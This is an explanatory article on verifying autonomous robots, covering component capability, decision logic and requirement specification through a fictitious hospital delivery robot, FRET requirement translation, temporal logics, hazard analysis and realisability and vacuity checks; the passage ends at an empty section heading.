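# Verifying autonomous robots: what the components can do, whether the decisions are correct, and whether the goal is specified

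## Three questions to ask about an autonomous robot

An autonomous robot is a machine that acts in the physical world and decides for itself how to reach the goals people give it. Examples include driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and hospital delivery robots. Because no human approves each action, the people who build, buy or license such a robot need evidence beforehand that it will behave as it should. Engineers produce this evidence through verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification, a statement of the required behaviour precise enough to check against.

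Verifying an autonomous robot requires evidence on three questions. The first, component capability, is whether a part of the robot, such as a detector, gripper, planner or controller, can do its job under stated conditions, and how often. The second, decision correctness, is whether the robot's decision logic chooses the action its specification requires, given the information it has. The third, goal specification, is whether anybody has written a precise statement of the intended behaviour, including what must never happen. A robot can do well on any two of these and fail on the other.

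### Autonomy and automation

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of autonomy. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a working group of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, lists characteristics on which there is some consensus: the system makes independent decisions to accomplish goals, humans intervene little, and the surroundings are complex and unpredictable. By that standard, a robot on an assembly line is automated rather than autonomous, even if it runs all day without help, because the factory controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it will do, including its decisions. Autonomy does not require intelligence, since quite a simple machine can be autonomous if its surroundings are complex enough.

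In the talk *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, Fisher (2019) places adaptive systems between automatic and autonomous ones. An automatic system carries out activities its designers fixed in advance. An adaptive system adjusts its behaviour using feedback from its surroundings, as a control loop does. An autonomous system makes decisions based on its current beliefs about its situation and its own goals. Verifying an autonomous robot is different in practice because nobody can list every situation it will meet and test each one.

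### From sensor to action

Many autonomous robots have a layered design. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes hardware at the bottom, continuous control above it and a decision-making program on top. Information passes up through the layers, and instructions pass back down to make the robot move.

Cameras and laser scanners produce raw numbers many times a second. A detector, usually a trained neural network, turns these numbers into reports of objects, such as a person 1.8 metres away and slightly to the left. Further code reduces the reports to environmental predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "person ahead". The decision logic uses the predicates to pick an action. A planner works out a path for that action, and a controller converts the path into motor commands that turn the wheels. The movement slightly changes the world, the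 sensors take new readings, and the cycle repeats.

The decision logic can be checked because its inputs are reduced to predicates. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that the decision program rarely uses exact sensor values and instead receives alerts that are either on or off. Ten such alerts have 1,024 combinations, and a computer can go through all of them, which it could never do with camera images. However, the decision logic cannot respond to anything the predicates leave out.

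Not every robot is built this way. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) notes that the driverless-car industry adopted end-to-end designs early on, in which one trained model maps observations straight to actions, and reports growing interest in modular designs. In the modular architecture it proposes, one module perceives, and a second predicts how the surroundings might react, chooses a plan and carries out only the plan's first action before the robot perceives again. A third module monitors the robot's internal state, such as its battery. Decision correctness is much harder to establish for an end-to-end design, which may have no predicates to inspect.

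### One blocked exit, three explanations

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. (The robot, hospital and figures are fictitious.) The hospital has given the supplier three requirements in ordinary language: the robot must stop for people, otherwise follow its route, and recharge when needed. The decision logic reads the predicates *person ahead*, *battery low* and *at destination*, and works down a list of priorities: stop, recharge, follow the route.

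These requirements are of three kinds. In Sifakis's vocabulary, stopping for people is an invariant goal, which the robot must maintain at every moment and never completes. Reaching a ward is a transient goal, which ends when the robot arrives. Sufficient battery charge is an operating condition, which the mission depends on but does not include. A low reading creates a new goal, to recharge. A verifier needs both kinds of goal, because a robot that never leaves the pharmacy would meet the requirement to stop for people without ever reaching a ward.

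The route runs past an emergency exit. One night the fire alarm goes off and a patient in a wheelchair comes down the corridor towards the exit. When a nurse arrives, the robot is blocking the exit and the patient cannot get out.

Perhaps the detector missed the patient because its training images included few wheelchairs. In that case, *person ahead* stayed false, and continuing was the correct decision given that information. The robot kept moving until its bumper touched the wheelchair and a switch cut the motors, leaving it stopped in front of the door.

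Or perhaps the detector worked and *person ahead* became true, but a programmer had ranked "follow route" above "stop", so the robot rolled on in the same way.

It is also possible that nothing malfunctioned. The robot was already passing the door when the patient came into view. The detector reported the patient, the stop rule took priority and the brakes held. The patient waited for the robot to move, so *person ahead* stayed true and the robot stayed where it was. It did exactly what the hospital had asked for, but nobody had specified what it should do when stopping blocks an emergency exit.

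The nurse sees the same scene each time, but each fault needs a different repair. The faulty detector needs new training data or a second sensor, and then someone has to measure again how often it finds people in wheelchairs. The faulty priority list needs a one-line edit and a check that "stop" now takes priority in every combination of predicates. For the missing requirement, somebody responsible for fire safety has to decide whether the robot should back away from the door, creep past it or do something else. Improving the detector would not have exposed the swapped priorities, and proving that the decision logic meets its requirements would not have stopped the robot from blocking the door.

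Fisher, Dennis and Webster ask separately whether a system makes only correct choices given its beliefs about its surroundings, and how accurate those beliefs are. "Belief" here is a technical term for information that the decision program holds. The robot with the poor detector endangered the patient unknowingly, but the one with the swapped priorities had the information and drove on anyway. Fisher and his colleagues consider it most important to rule out such knowing choices, partly because a checker can do that without a perfect model of the real world, which nobody will ever have.

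Fisher draws a related distinction between reliability, whether the robot works dependably and predictably, and beneficiality, whether it is trying to help people rather than harm them. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2022), which Fisher co-wrote, illustrates the difference with the killer robot in *The Terminator*, which people would prefer to be unreliable, given its aims. Beneficiality concerns why a system acts, so it covers both the goals people have given it and the choices it makes in pursuing them. It does not match any one of the three questions, and the robot that obeyed its stop rule is hard to classify by it. That robot was reliable and its program aimed to keep people safe, but it failed because its written goals did not cover the situation.

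### How the answers fit together

In logical form, with ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "implies", the relation is:

component guarantees ∧ correct decisions ∧ true assumptions about the world ⇒ specification

The hospital robot shows why the assumptions about the world are needed. Stated precisely, the stop requirement is that the robot must never be moving when it touches a person. The robot travels at 1 metre per second. The supplier guarantees that *person ahead* becomes true within 0.2 seconds of a person coming within 2 metres, and that the brakes, once commanded, slow the robot to rest at a constant rate over 0.5 metres, which takes 1 second. (Engineers usually write such a guarantee together with the conditions it depends on, and call the pair a contract.) The decision logic commands a stop the instant *person ahead* becomes true.

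That is not yet enough, because the robot covers 0.7 metres in those 1.2 seconds and the person may be walking towards it. If people in the corridor walk no faster than 1 metre per second, they cover at most 1.2 metres. The total is at most 1.9 metres, so the robot stops with at least 10 centimetres to spare. Someone hurrying at 1.5 metres per second would cover 1.8 metres, bringing the total to 2.5 metres. Only 2 metres are available, so the two would collide while the robot was still moving. Every component would have performed as guaranteed and the decision logic would have chosen correctly, but the specification would fail because the assumption about walking speed was false. The proof also does not cover someone stepping out of a side room one metre ahead.

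If a premise of the proof is false, the robot may still go for months without touching anyone, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect it. No real detector works every time, so in practice its guarantee is a detection rate, and the proof's conclusion is correspondingly weaker.

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, gives an aviation example with the same structure, taken from the software engineer Michael Jackson. An aircraft should be able to use reverse thrust only while it is moving on the runway. The control software cannot sense this directly, so designers rely on wheel sensors. The argument combines a component guarantee (the sensors pulse exactly when the wheels turn), a decision rule (the software enables reverse thrust exactly when it receives pulses) and an assumption about the world (the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving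 on the runway). The requirement follows from the three together. But the assumption is not always true. At Warsaw in 1993, an airliner touched down so lightly on a wet runway that reverse thrust would not engage. Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out the underlying framework, which separates requirements, specifications and knowledge of the surroundings, in their 1997 paper *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*.

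Even with true premises, a proof shows only that a robot meets its specification, not that the specification describes what people want. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes two ways a verified system can still disappoint people: its assumptions about the environment are false, or it satisfies the formal requirement but people dislike the result. In the paper's example, a requirement for a cleaning robot should concern how clean the floor is, not how much dirt the robot picks up. Nobody can prove that the specification is desirable, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. Validation is the process of checking that the specification and the system are what people wanted. Easterbrook divides it into two questions: whether the engineers found all the relevant requirements,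 and whether they found all the relevant facts about the world. Two competent people can disagree about either, whereas a machine could in principle do the verification if the documents were precise enough.

### The methods in brief

Fisher repeats an old engineers' formula in which verification means asking "are we building the system right?" and validation means asking "are we building the right system?"

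Temporal logic is a notation for statements about time. Its two most common operators are "always", written □, and "eventually", written ◇. An invariant goal uses "always". For example, □(person ahead ⇒ stop) means that at every moment, if a person is ahead, the robot chooses to stop. The recharging requirement uses both operators. It is written □(battery low ⇒ ◇ at charger), which means that whenever the battery is low, the robot will reach its charger at some later moment.

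Model checking automatically searches every behaviour of a model, or of the program itself, for a violation of such a formula. If it finds one, it returns the sequence of events as a counterexample. For the hospital robot's recharging formula, a model checker would find a run in which the battery is low and *person ahead* stays true for ever, so the stop rule keeps the robot in place until its battery is flat. The engineers can then either add the assumption that people eventually move aside or change the required behaviour, but the counterexample does not determine which they should do. Model checking would also not reveal any problem with the emergency exit, since no predicate or formula refers to exits.

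Simulation runs the robot's software in a virtual copy of its surroundings. It allows many trials, including ones that would be dangerous with real people, but errors in the virtual copy carry over into the results. Physical testing uses the real machine on real floors, so it reveals problems such as slippery linoleum and worn brakes, but it allows far fewer trials. Both methods examine only a sample of the possible behaviours. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) consider them insufficient on their own to ensure that an autonomous robot is correct.

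Different layers of the robot need different methods. Fisher, Dennis and Webster recommend formal verification, meaning mathematical and logical proof techniques such as model checking, for the decision program. They propose mathematical analysis with simulated tests for the control layer, and tests in real surroundings for the hardware. Fisher calls the result for the decision program certainty, which is fair if he means certainty that the program satisfies the formulas somebody wrote down.

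### Why the work starts with the specification

Neither of the other questions can be answered without a specification. Whether "stop" should outrank "follow route" depends on what the hospital wants. Whether a detector range of 2 metres is enough depends on a stated stopping requirement and a stated walking speed. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a vehicle have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Testing this directly would mean putting unverified vehicles on the road for a very long time. Engineers of conventional systems instead derive reliability figures for the sensors, actuators and control system that together achieve the overall rate, and they can only do so once somebody has stated that rate.

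Leahy and colleagues call precise, consistent and complete requirements a prerequisite for verification. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance et al., 2023) adds that the specification should be separate from verification and come before it. If a verifier inferred the intended behaviour from the robot's program, the program would always pass.

Clients seldom supply requirements this exact. In his talk, Fisher answers the question of where requirements come from with "They don't!" Verifiers instead hear "Is it safe?", "Is it usable?" or even "Is it nice?", and have to extract formulas from regulations, safety and security needs, ethics and preferences. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark report a common observation in software verification that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

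Engineers can start with the specification and revise it later. Easterbrook warns that developers who freeze their requirements early risk delivering something useless, because the world changes and because people discover what they want by seeing a system at work. Hospital staff may well have thought of the emergency exits only after the robot had blocked one. If they add a rule about exits, the decision logic needs a new predicate, *at exit*. Some component has to supply that predicate, and the engineers must measure that component and check the decision logic again.

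## Writing down what the robot should do

Engineers write a robot's specification in six steps. They identify the people the robot will affect, state the conditions in which it will work, analyse the hazards, write requirements in restricted English, translate these into logic, and record which hazard each formula came from. They usually repeat the steps, because a hazard found late can change an earlier requirement.

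### People and operating conditions

Leahy and colleagues note that an autonomous robot in the real world has many new stakeholders, including users, bystanders and regulators. The hospital robot's users are the pharmacists who load it and the nurses who unload it, and the supplier consulted both. The patient in the wheelchair was a bystander. The hospital's fire-safety officer would have asked about exits straight away but never saw the requirements.

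The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the makers designed the robot. The term comes from driverless cars, where the conditions include geography, time of day and whether certain traffic is present. The hospital robot's domain might be level indoor corridors with the lights on and nobody walking faster than 1 metre per second. The stopping proof depended on the walking speed. Once that condition is in writing, the nurses can object that they often hurry at 1.5 metres per second, and the supplier then has to slow the robot down or make it detect people at least 2.5 metres away.

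### Finding the hazards

A hazard analysis is an organised search for ways a system could cause harm. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method long established in industry, analysts ask how each part of a design could deviate from its intended behaviour. SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) adapts the method to software and uses five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. For the hospital robot's step "stop when a person is ahead", these correspond to failing to stop, stopping for nobody, stopping so early that it holds up a trolley behind it, stopping too late, and braking so hard that the medicines fall off. The analysts record each deviation's causes and consequences, any existing safeguards and a recommendation. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), SHARD belongs inside the design process rather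 than in an outside audit, and its results depend on how imaginatively the analysts apply the guide words.

None of the five words leads directly to the blocked exit, because the robot stopped when it should have. In another method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts also look for accidents that arise from interactions between parts that are all working. They ask when an action would be unsafe even if the robot performed it perfectly, and "stopping in front of a fire exit" is a natural answer.

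In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (2021), Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues used both methods on a two-armed robot that helps people put on jackets, shoes or surgical gowns. They applied SHARD to a flowchart of about 20 robot steps and found 105 hazards from robot errors. They applied STPA to the user's actions and found 41 more. Their severity scale ran from annoyance through discomfort and bruising to strains and sprains. They gave annoyance its own level because a robot that keeps making people wait may lose their trust.

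A second researcher then checked the analysis for gaps and found that it covered the timing of joint actions poorly, largely ignored harm to pets and relatives who wander into the robot's reach, and left out slow effects, such as a user becoming dependent because the robot helps too much. The paper proposes a new guide word, "periodically", to capture these slow effects. It also questions the emergency stop that safety standards often recommend, because a sudden stop can injure someone whom the robot is dressing or helping to balance.

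### Sentences that a computer can translate

A hazard analysis produces recommendations in ordinary English. The fire-safety officer might write "the robot must clear the exits when the fire alarm sounds" without giving a time limit. NASA's open-source Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) makes the writer fill such gaps. The writer enters a sentence in a restricted English called FRETISH, and the tool translates it into temporal logic.

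*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes five fields in a FRETISH sentence, apart from the fixed word "shall". A NASA tutorial uses questions about the intended behaviour to fill them in. For the fire exit, the questions and answers could be as follows.

| Field | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | During which part of the run does this apply? | Omitted, so the whole run |
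| Condition | What triggers the response? | whenever fire_alarm |
| Component | Which part of the system must comply? | Robot |
| Timing | When must the response hold? | within 10 seconds |
| Response | What must the component achieve? | exit_clear |

The sentence is then "whenever fire_alarm Robot shall within 10 seconds satisfy exit_clear". Only the component, the "shall" and the response are required. If the writer leaves out the timing, FRET assumes "eventually", which is too weak for a fire exit because it sets no deadline.

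### From the sentence to a formula

FRET assembles the formula from the fields using the rules in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025). For the exit sentence, these rules give the following steps.

The translation starts with the timing and response. "Within 10 seconds satisfy exit_clear" becomes ◇≤10 exit_clear, which means the exit is clear now or at some moment in the next 10 seconds.

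"Whenever" means the demand applies at every moment when the condition is true, so the formula becomes □(fire alarm ⇒ ◇≤10 exit clear).

The scope comes last. The writer omitted it, so the formula stays as it is. A scope such as "in delivery_mode" would add clauses marking where the mode begins and ends.

The choice of "whenever" matters. FRET also offers "upon", which triggers the response only when the condition becomes true. With ○ for "at the next moment", the "upon" version is:

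□((¬fire alarm ∧ ○ fire alarm) ⇒ ○ ◇≤10 exit clear) ∧ (fire alarm ⇒ ◇≤10 exit clear)

The first half covers an alarm that starts during the run, and the second covers one that is already sounding at the start. A robot could satisfy this formula by moving aside once and then parking in front of the door again. The "whenever" version is stronger because it never lets the robot block the exit for more than 10 seconds at a stretch, but the robot could still move back and forth, repeatedly blocking and clearing the exit. To keep the exit clear, the engineers need a second sentence: "whenever fire_alarm & exit_clear Robot shall at the next timepoint satisfy exit_clear".

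Specialists make mistakes with such formulas too. Mavridou and her colleagues tested their translation rules on more than 7,000 randomly generated models and found that an early version wrongly produced formulas that imposed no requirement if a mode never ended. People also misread correct formulas, so someone still needs to check that a translated requirement matches what its writer meant.

Finally, the engineers give the formula an identifier that links it to its hazard. Anyone who later asks why the robot must leave the doorway within 10 seconds, or wants to relax the limit, can follow the link and see that a blocked doorway could stop a patient from getting out. FRET can record one requirement as the "child" of another, but Farrell and colleagues note that it does not check whether the two are logically related.

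### Choosing a logic

Linear temporal logic is enough when a requirement concerns only true-or-false statements and their order, such as "the robot collects the medicine before it enters the ward" or "the robot eventually reaches the ward". Its basic form does not measure time, so "eventually" sets no deadline.

Metric temporal logic adds time limits to temporal logic. In a robot software example from *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), if a robot's current consumption and the wind speed both stay above set thresholds, consumption must fall back to its threshold within 10 seconds. FRET translates that sentence into metric temporal logic.

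Signal temporal logic puts measured quantities directly into the formula. For the hospital robot, □(distance < 2 ⇒ ◇≤1.2 speed = 0) means that whenever a person is within 2 metres, the robot stops within 1.2 seconds. The logic can also measure by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. If the rule is to stay more than 0.5 metres from people, a run with a closest approach of 0.7 metres passes by 0.2 metres, and one with a closest approach of 0.4 metres fails by 0.1 metres. This margin helps testers find near misses.

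Probabilistic logic is for requirements that no component can meet every time. In the logic that Mavridou and her colleagues use, P≥0.99[φ] means that φ holds with probability at least 0.99. The position of the P matters. If the hospital wrote P≥0.99[□(fire alarm ⇒ ◇≤10 exit clear)], a robot that never clears an exit would satisfy the requirement as long as the alarm sounds in fewer than one run in a hundred. The safer version is □(fire alarm ⇒ P≥0.99[◇≤10 exit clear]), which requires at least a 99% chance of success after an alarm. This is why FRET puts its probability field just before the timing field.

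The team tried the extended language on 391 requirements from the research literature, a public benchmark and an aviation company, and could express 334 of them. Most of the others needed forms of timing that FRET lacks, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units". In their own projects, Farrell and colleagues found that FRET also lacked quantifiers, the logical terms for "every" and "some". For an aircraft engine controller, they had to imitate "every sensor" with a naming convention. For a lung ventilator, they formalised only 121 of the 142 requirements they considered.

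### 146 requirements for a dressing robot

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, worked through the whole process of turning hazards into formulas for the dressing robot. They started from 146 requirements in ordinary English, which equals the total of the 105 robot errors and 41 user errors in the earlier hazard analysis. Each requirement had a letter showing its origin: R for a robot error, S for a user error at one stage of dressing, and C for a user error that could happen at any stage.

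The requirements were also categorised by the aspect of teamwork they concerned. The largest category was safety and risk, with 48 requirements, followed by communication and decision support, with 42. Another 34 concerned the team's capabilities and authority, including the user's power to override the robot. Of the rest, 11 concerned shared information, 10 concerned control and coordination, and one concerned performance monitoring.

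Two researchers translated the requirements into FRETISH over 10 weeks, producing 117 distinct sentences. They spent about 10 hours with an expert who had run dressing experiments, and this expert and a FRET specialist checked every sentence. Requirements from different hazards often demanded the same behaviour, which reduced the total, although some requirements also had to be split. One recommendation for a user who obstructs the robot's path was to track the user, warn them at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop. The researchers divided it into three requirements, one of which was identical to a requirement from another stage of dressing. They counted the shared requirement once but kept both identifiers so that neither hazard would be lost.

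To formalise the requirements, the team had to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five clock ticks in another. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. The expert based these figures on laboratory experience. They are now precise enough to dispute, and 0.9 should be disputed because it would let the robot miss one potential collision in ten.

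Of the 117 sentences, 70% used one of two timing words. Forty-four used "immediately", as when the robot loses track of the user and must stop, and 38 used "before", as when the robot must check that it has the right garment before confirming it. In four earlier projects, Farrell and colleagues had mostly used "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint". In a formula, "immediately" means the same time step, but a real arm takes time to stop, so such a requirement doesn't specify how much delay is safe.

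The team then checked whether the requirements were realisable, meaning that some program could satisfy all of them whatever the user and surroundings did. The checker found two conflicts, both involving the same requirement. The robot had to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately, but if the user's speech was incomplete or background noise was too loud, it first had to use more than one channel of communication. No robot could obey both rules when a command was both ambiguous and incomplete. The researchers proposed a correction but did not report whether it removed the conflict.

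The checker also found that four of the six categories left the robot's starting state unclear. Other conflicts may remain, because the checker timed out on several groups of requirements and did not account for probabilities. The team also ran it on one category at a time, so it could not find conflicts between categories, such as between a safety rule and a communication rule.

All 146 requirements ended up with a FRETISH version, but the translation lost some of their meaning. The source requirements described items as "valid", "accurate", "correct" or "safe". The expert explained that these terms depended on each other, so something correct also had to be valid and accurate, but FRET cannot express such a dependency. The translation also merged two requirements, one for the robot to listen for the user's voice while giving audio feedback and another for it to stop the feedback when the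 user spoke. Both became the same FRETISH sentence, which leaves out the requirement to listen.

### Rules with exceptions

Two of the hospital robot's requirements also conflict. One is □(person ahead ⇒ stop), and the new one is that the robot must clear the exit within 10 seconds of an alarm. If the patient in the wheelchair is waiting in front of the robot when an alarm sounds, the robot cannot meet both. The fire-safety officer might add an exception so that the robot stops for people unless it is blocking an exit during an alarm, in which case it backs away slowly.

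Social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) requirements often have this shape. Mavridou and colleagues list a restricted language, also called SLEEC, among the tools for writing requirements. A SLEEC rule has a trigger, a response and, after the word "unless", the exceptions. For the hospital robot, one rule might be that when the robot arrives at a ward, it announces the patient's name within 10 seconds, unless a visitor is present, in which case it sends the name to a nurse's phone. Announcing the name helps the medicine reach the right person, and the exception protects the patient's privacy.

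In logic the rule needs three formulas:

□((arrived ∧ ¬visitor present) ⇒ ◇≤10 name announced)

□((arrived ∧ visitor present) ⇒ ◇≤10 nurse messaged)

□(visitor present ⇒ ¬name announced)

The third is easy to forget. Without it, the robot could message the nurse and still announce the name in front of the visitor, because the exception only removes the duty to announce it.

Engineers used to handle legal and ethical requirements during design and did not verify them separately. Leahy and colleagues argue that this no longer works when compliance depends on the robot's decisions, so someone has to turn the requirements into behaviour that a verifier can check. The right people to write the rules often come from outside engineering. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital triage system that applies rules specified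 by clinicians. The system suggests diagnoses and tests, and a clinician makes the final judgement.

The main objection to such rules is that they can't list every exception. The visitor might be the patient's interpreter, or the medicine might be urgent. People are expected to act reasonably in unlisted cases, but Leahy and colleagues consider "reasonable" very difficult to turn into requirements. The rules are still useful because a checker can verify the cases they cover, and the hospital can see which cases it has decided. In other cases, the specification can require the robot to ask a person.

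### Specifying what the robot should recognise

All these rules rely on predicates such as *person ahead* and *visitor present*, and no simple formula defines a person in terms of camera pixels. Leahy and colleagues consider the rule that a vehicle should stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian it sees. To follow this rule, the vehicle must perceive the pedestrian, decide what to do and carry out the decision, and each step needs a different kind of requirement.

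A practical solution is to specify how the predicate should relate to the world, without defining a person. For the hospital robot this could be □(person within 2 metres ⇒ P≥0.99[◇≤0.2 person ahead]). Here "person within 2 metres" is the truth, which testers establish separately, for example by labelling video by hand, and "person ahead" is the detector's report. The aviation requirements that Mavridou and her colleagues formalised use the same approach. In one, whenever something strays onto the runway during automatic take-off, the aircraft's perception system must detect it at the next time step with probability above 0.99.

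This makes the requirement testable but moves part of the specification into the labels. If the video's labellers do not count someone in a wheelchair as a person, the detector can pass the test and still miss the patient. The 99% also means little without the operational design domain, since a detector may do much better in a bright corridor than a dark one. The specification therefore needs labelling instructions and a description of the test conditions as well as the formula.

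Some parts of perception have exact specifications. A 2022 competition for program verifiers used a routine from the vision software of a debris-removal robot that thins out the points in a three-dimensional image. The required properties were easy to state. For instance, the output must have no more points than the input and must stay within the same boundaries. Proving them was harder, and the best teams completed two of the five tasks.

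### When the goal can no longer be met

If the alarm sounds while there are people both in front of the hospital robot and behind it, the robot cannot clear the exit without pushing somebody. Leahy and colleagues find that researchers have worked less on specifying reasonable behaviour for such situations than on specifying the desired behaviour. In their example, a monitor detects that a vehicle's brakes have weakened. The vehicle could brake earlier, avoid dangerous roads or stop altogether, but detecting the problem is not enough to decide which it should do.

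Somebody has to make that choice in advance and write it down as a requirement with its own trigger. For a mine-inspection drone in the 2026 workshop report, engineers specified that after a failure such as a lost signal, the drone should retrace its path and land safely. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) requires the dressing robot to abort safely if a snag or discomfort persists, and to offer the user options for further help. This is more considerate than just stopping, which could leave someone with an arm stuck in a sleeve, but "safely" still has to be defined for each stage of dressing.

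The hospital might decide that a trapped robot should release its wheels within two seconds, so that people can push it away. That response needs its own hazard analysis, because a robot with free wheels could roll down a ramp. The engineers also have to add an exception to the original exit requirement, or the robot would violate its specification even when it did the best thing available. Detecting when a running robot needs a fallback is a separate problem.

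### Is specification the bottleneck?

Rozier argued in *Specification* (2016) that specification is the biggest bottleneck in applying formal methods to autonomous systems. Her evidence came from studies of automated air traffic control. In the first, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs for a model checker, which then ran for less than 10 hours. In a larger study, preparing 1,620 checks took over 1,000 person-hours. The checks ran for an average of about five minutes each, or roughly 135 hours in total.

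These figures show that preparation takes longer than checking, but they do not give the time spent on specification separately, because the inputs also included models of the system. Rozier expected that computers would eventually be able to generate such models from specifications, leaving the specifications as the remaining problem. She also reported that some critical systems at NASA never had formal requirements, and that some projects defined theirs only at the testing stage. She did not consider extracting specifications from existing code a full solution, because there is no code at the early design stage.

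Translation has since become much easier. In 2016 Rozier listed whether structured English was better than ordinary English for this purpose as an open question. FRET now produces a formula from a structured sentence in milliseconds. Language models can help turn ordinary English into structured sentences, and Mavridou and colleagues found in one project that translations were more accurate when the requirements were first put into FRETISH than when they were translated directly into logic. They also cite gains of 18–43% from using an intermediate language, but that figure comes from a study of translating program code and may not apply to requirements.

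Deciding what the requirements mean is still slow. Mavridou and colleagues needed about 30 hours of discussion over several months to confirm that the formulas for the aviation company's 21 requirements matched the intended meaning, even though their partner knew formal logic. A language model could have suggested 30 seconds for the dressing robot's "timely" response, but someone who knew about dressing people would still have had to judge whether that was safe.

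Language models have also made good specifications more valuable. The organisers of a seminar on specification at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, expect generating code from high-level specifications to become a dominant way of developing software. A mistake in the specification would then be carried into the program.

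## Checking that the written requirement is the intended one

Suppose the hospital robot's supplier writes the stopping requirement as "always, if a person is detected, eventually stop":

□(person detected ⇒ ◇ stopped)

Three bad robots satisfy this formula, even though it looks reasonable. One stops ten minutes after it detects someone, by which time it has probably hit them. Another never leaves the pharmacy, so it is always stopped. A third has a broken detector, so *person detected* never becomes true and the robot never has to stop. Engineers can look for such faults by checking consistency, realisability and vacuity, and by showing people examples of what the formula allows.

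### Consistency and realisability

Requirements are consistent if at least one possible behaviour satisfies them all. To check this, a program translates the formulas into an automaton, an abstract machine that reads a sequence of events and accepts it if the formulas hold. The program then searches for a sequence that the automaton accepts. Every formula of linear temporal logic can be translated this way (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). The stopping formula is consistent, since even the bad robots satisfy it.

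Consistency is a weak test. Suppose one manager wants the robot to freeze when the fire alarm sounds, so that nobody trips over it, and another wants it to keep moving so that it gets out of the corridor:

□(fire alarm ⇒ stopped)

□(fire alarm ⇒ ¬stopped)

These rules are consistent because both hold if the alarm never sounds. A consistency check would reject them only if the engineers also stated that the alarm will sound at some point.

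Realisability is a stricter check, and it exposed the conflict over ambiguous commands to the dressing robot. The checker treats it as a game in which the surroundings control the inputs, such as alarms and people, and the program controls the outputs. The program must satisfy the formulas whatever the inputs are. The alarm rules fail because the program cannot prevent the alarm from sounding.

If the program has a winning strategy, a technique called reactive synthesis can generate the program automatically. For the stopping formula, the simplest winning strategy is never to move. The engineers can rule that out by adding a delivery requirement, with the time in seconds:

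□(delivery requested ⇒ ◇≤600 at destination)

Once the stopping rule keeps the robot still while someone is in front of it, the two requirements are no longer realisable together, because a person who never moves can block a delivery just as one could block recharging. The engineers might therefore assume that the corridor is clear for five unbroken minutes during each delivery, which is longer than the route takes. Such an assumption can create a new loophole if the robot can influence whether it is true. For example, a robot that parks across a narrow passage may keep people standing in front of it. The assumption is then false, so the robot no longer has to deliver anything.

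A realisability checker also doesn't account for the brakes unless the engineers model them. Without that model, it treats *stopped* as something the program can switch on at any time, so it would pass a requirement that the robot stop within a hundredth of a second.

### Vacuity

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A formula holds vacuously if it is true only because its condition never arises, for example because a detector is broken. Engineers can't tell whether a formula holds vacuously from the formula alone, so they need a model of the robot or recordings of it at work.

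One test is to replace the response with false and check the formula again. If □(person detected ⇒ false) also holds, the robot in the model never detects anybody, so the original result is no evidence that it would stop. Another test is to delete the condition, which leaves □◇ stopped. This holds for the robot that never moves, but also for any robot that keeps stopping at wards to unload. Such a robot could ignore people completely and still satisfy the original formula.

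Adding a separate detection requirement, like the 99% rule for *person ahead*, rules out the broken detector. The vacuity check is not enough because it shows only that the condition arises at least once, so a detector that detected one person in a thousand would pass.

### Reviewing examples

The robot that stops ten minutes late passes all these checks because a long delay is not a logical error, so somebody has to see the behaviour and object to it. A computer can generate runs that satisfy the formula and runs that violate it, and people who know the job can judge whether each run is acceptable.

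A nurse who sees the ten-minute run will reject it, so the engineers add a deadline of 1 second, the time the brakes need:

□(person detected ⇒ ◇≤1 stopped)

The computer might then produce a run in which the robot stops for an instant and drives on into the person. To exclude this, the engineers add a rule that a stopped robot stays stopped for as long as it detects someone:

□((person detected ∧ stopped) ⇒ ○(stopped ∨ ¬person detected))

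The formula still allows a robot with a flickering detector to creep forward each time the signal drops out, and another round of review might expose that. It also helps to review runs that violate the formula. In one, a person steps aside after 0.3 seconds and the robot slows down without stopping. The formula forbids this, but the nurse may think it is fine, which would mean the requirement is too strict.

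Reviewers have limited patience, so the examples need to be informative. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes how to find a behaviour on which two candidate formulas disagree. The program first searches short sequences of events. If none separates the candidates, it builds an automaton for each formula and combines them into one that accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy one formula but not the other. If the combined automaton accepts nothing, the formulas mean the same thing. Otherwise, the program shows a person one of the accepted sequences and asks whether it fits the intended requirement. Either answer eliminates one of the formulas.

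### How well people judge specifications

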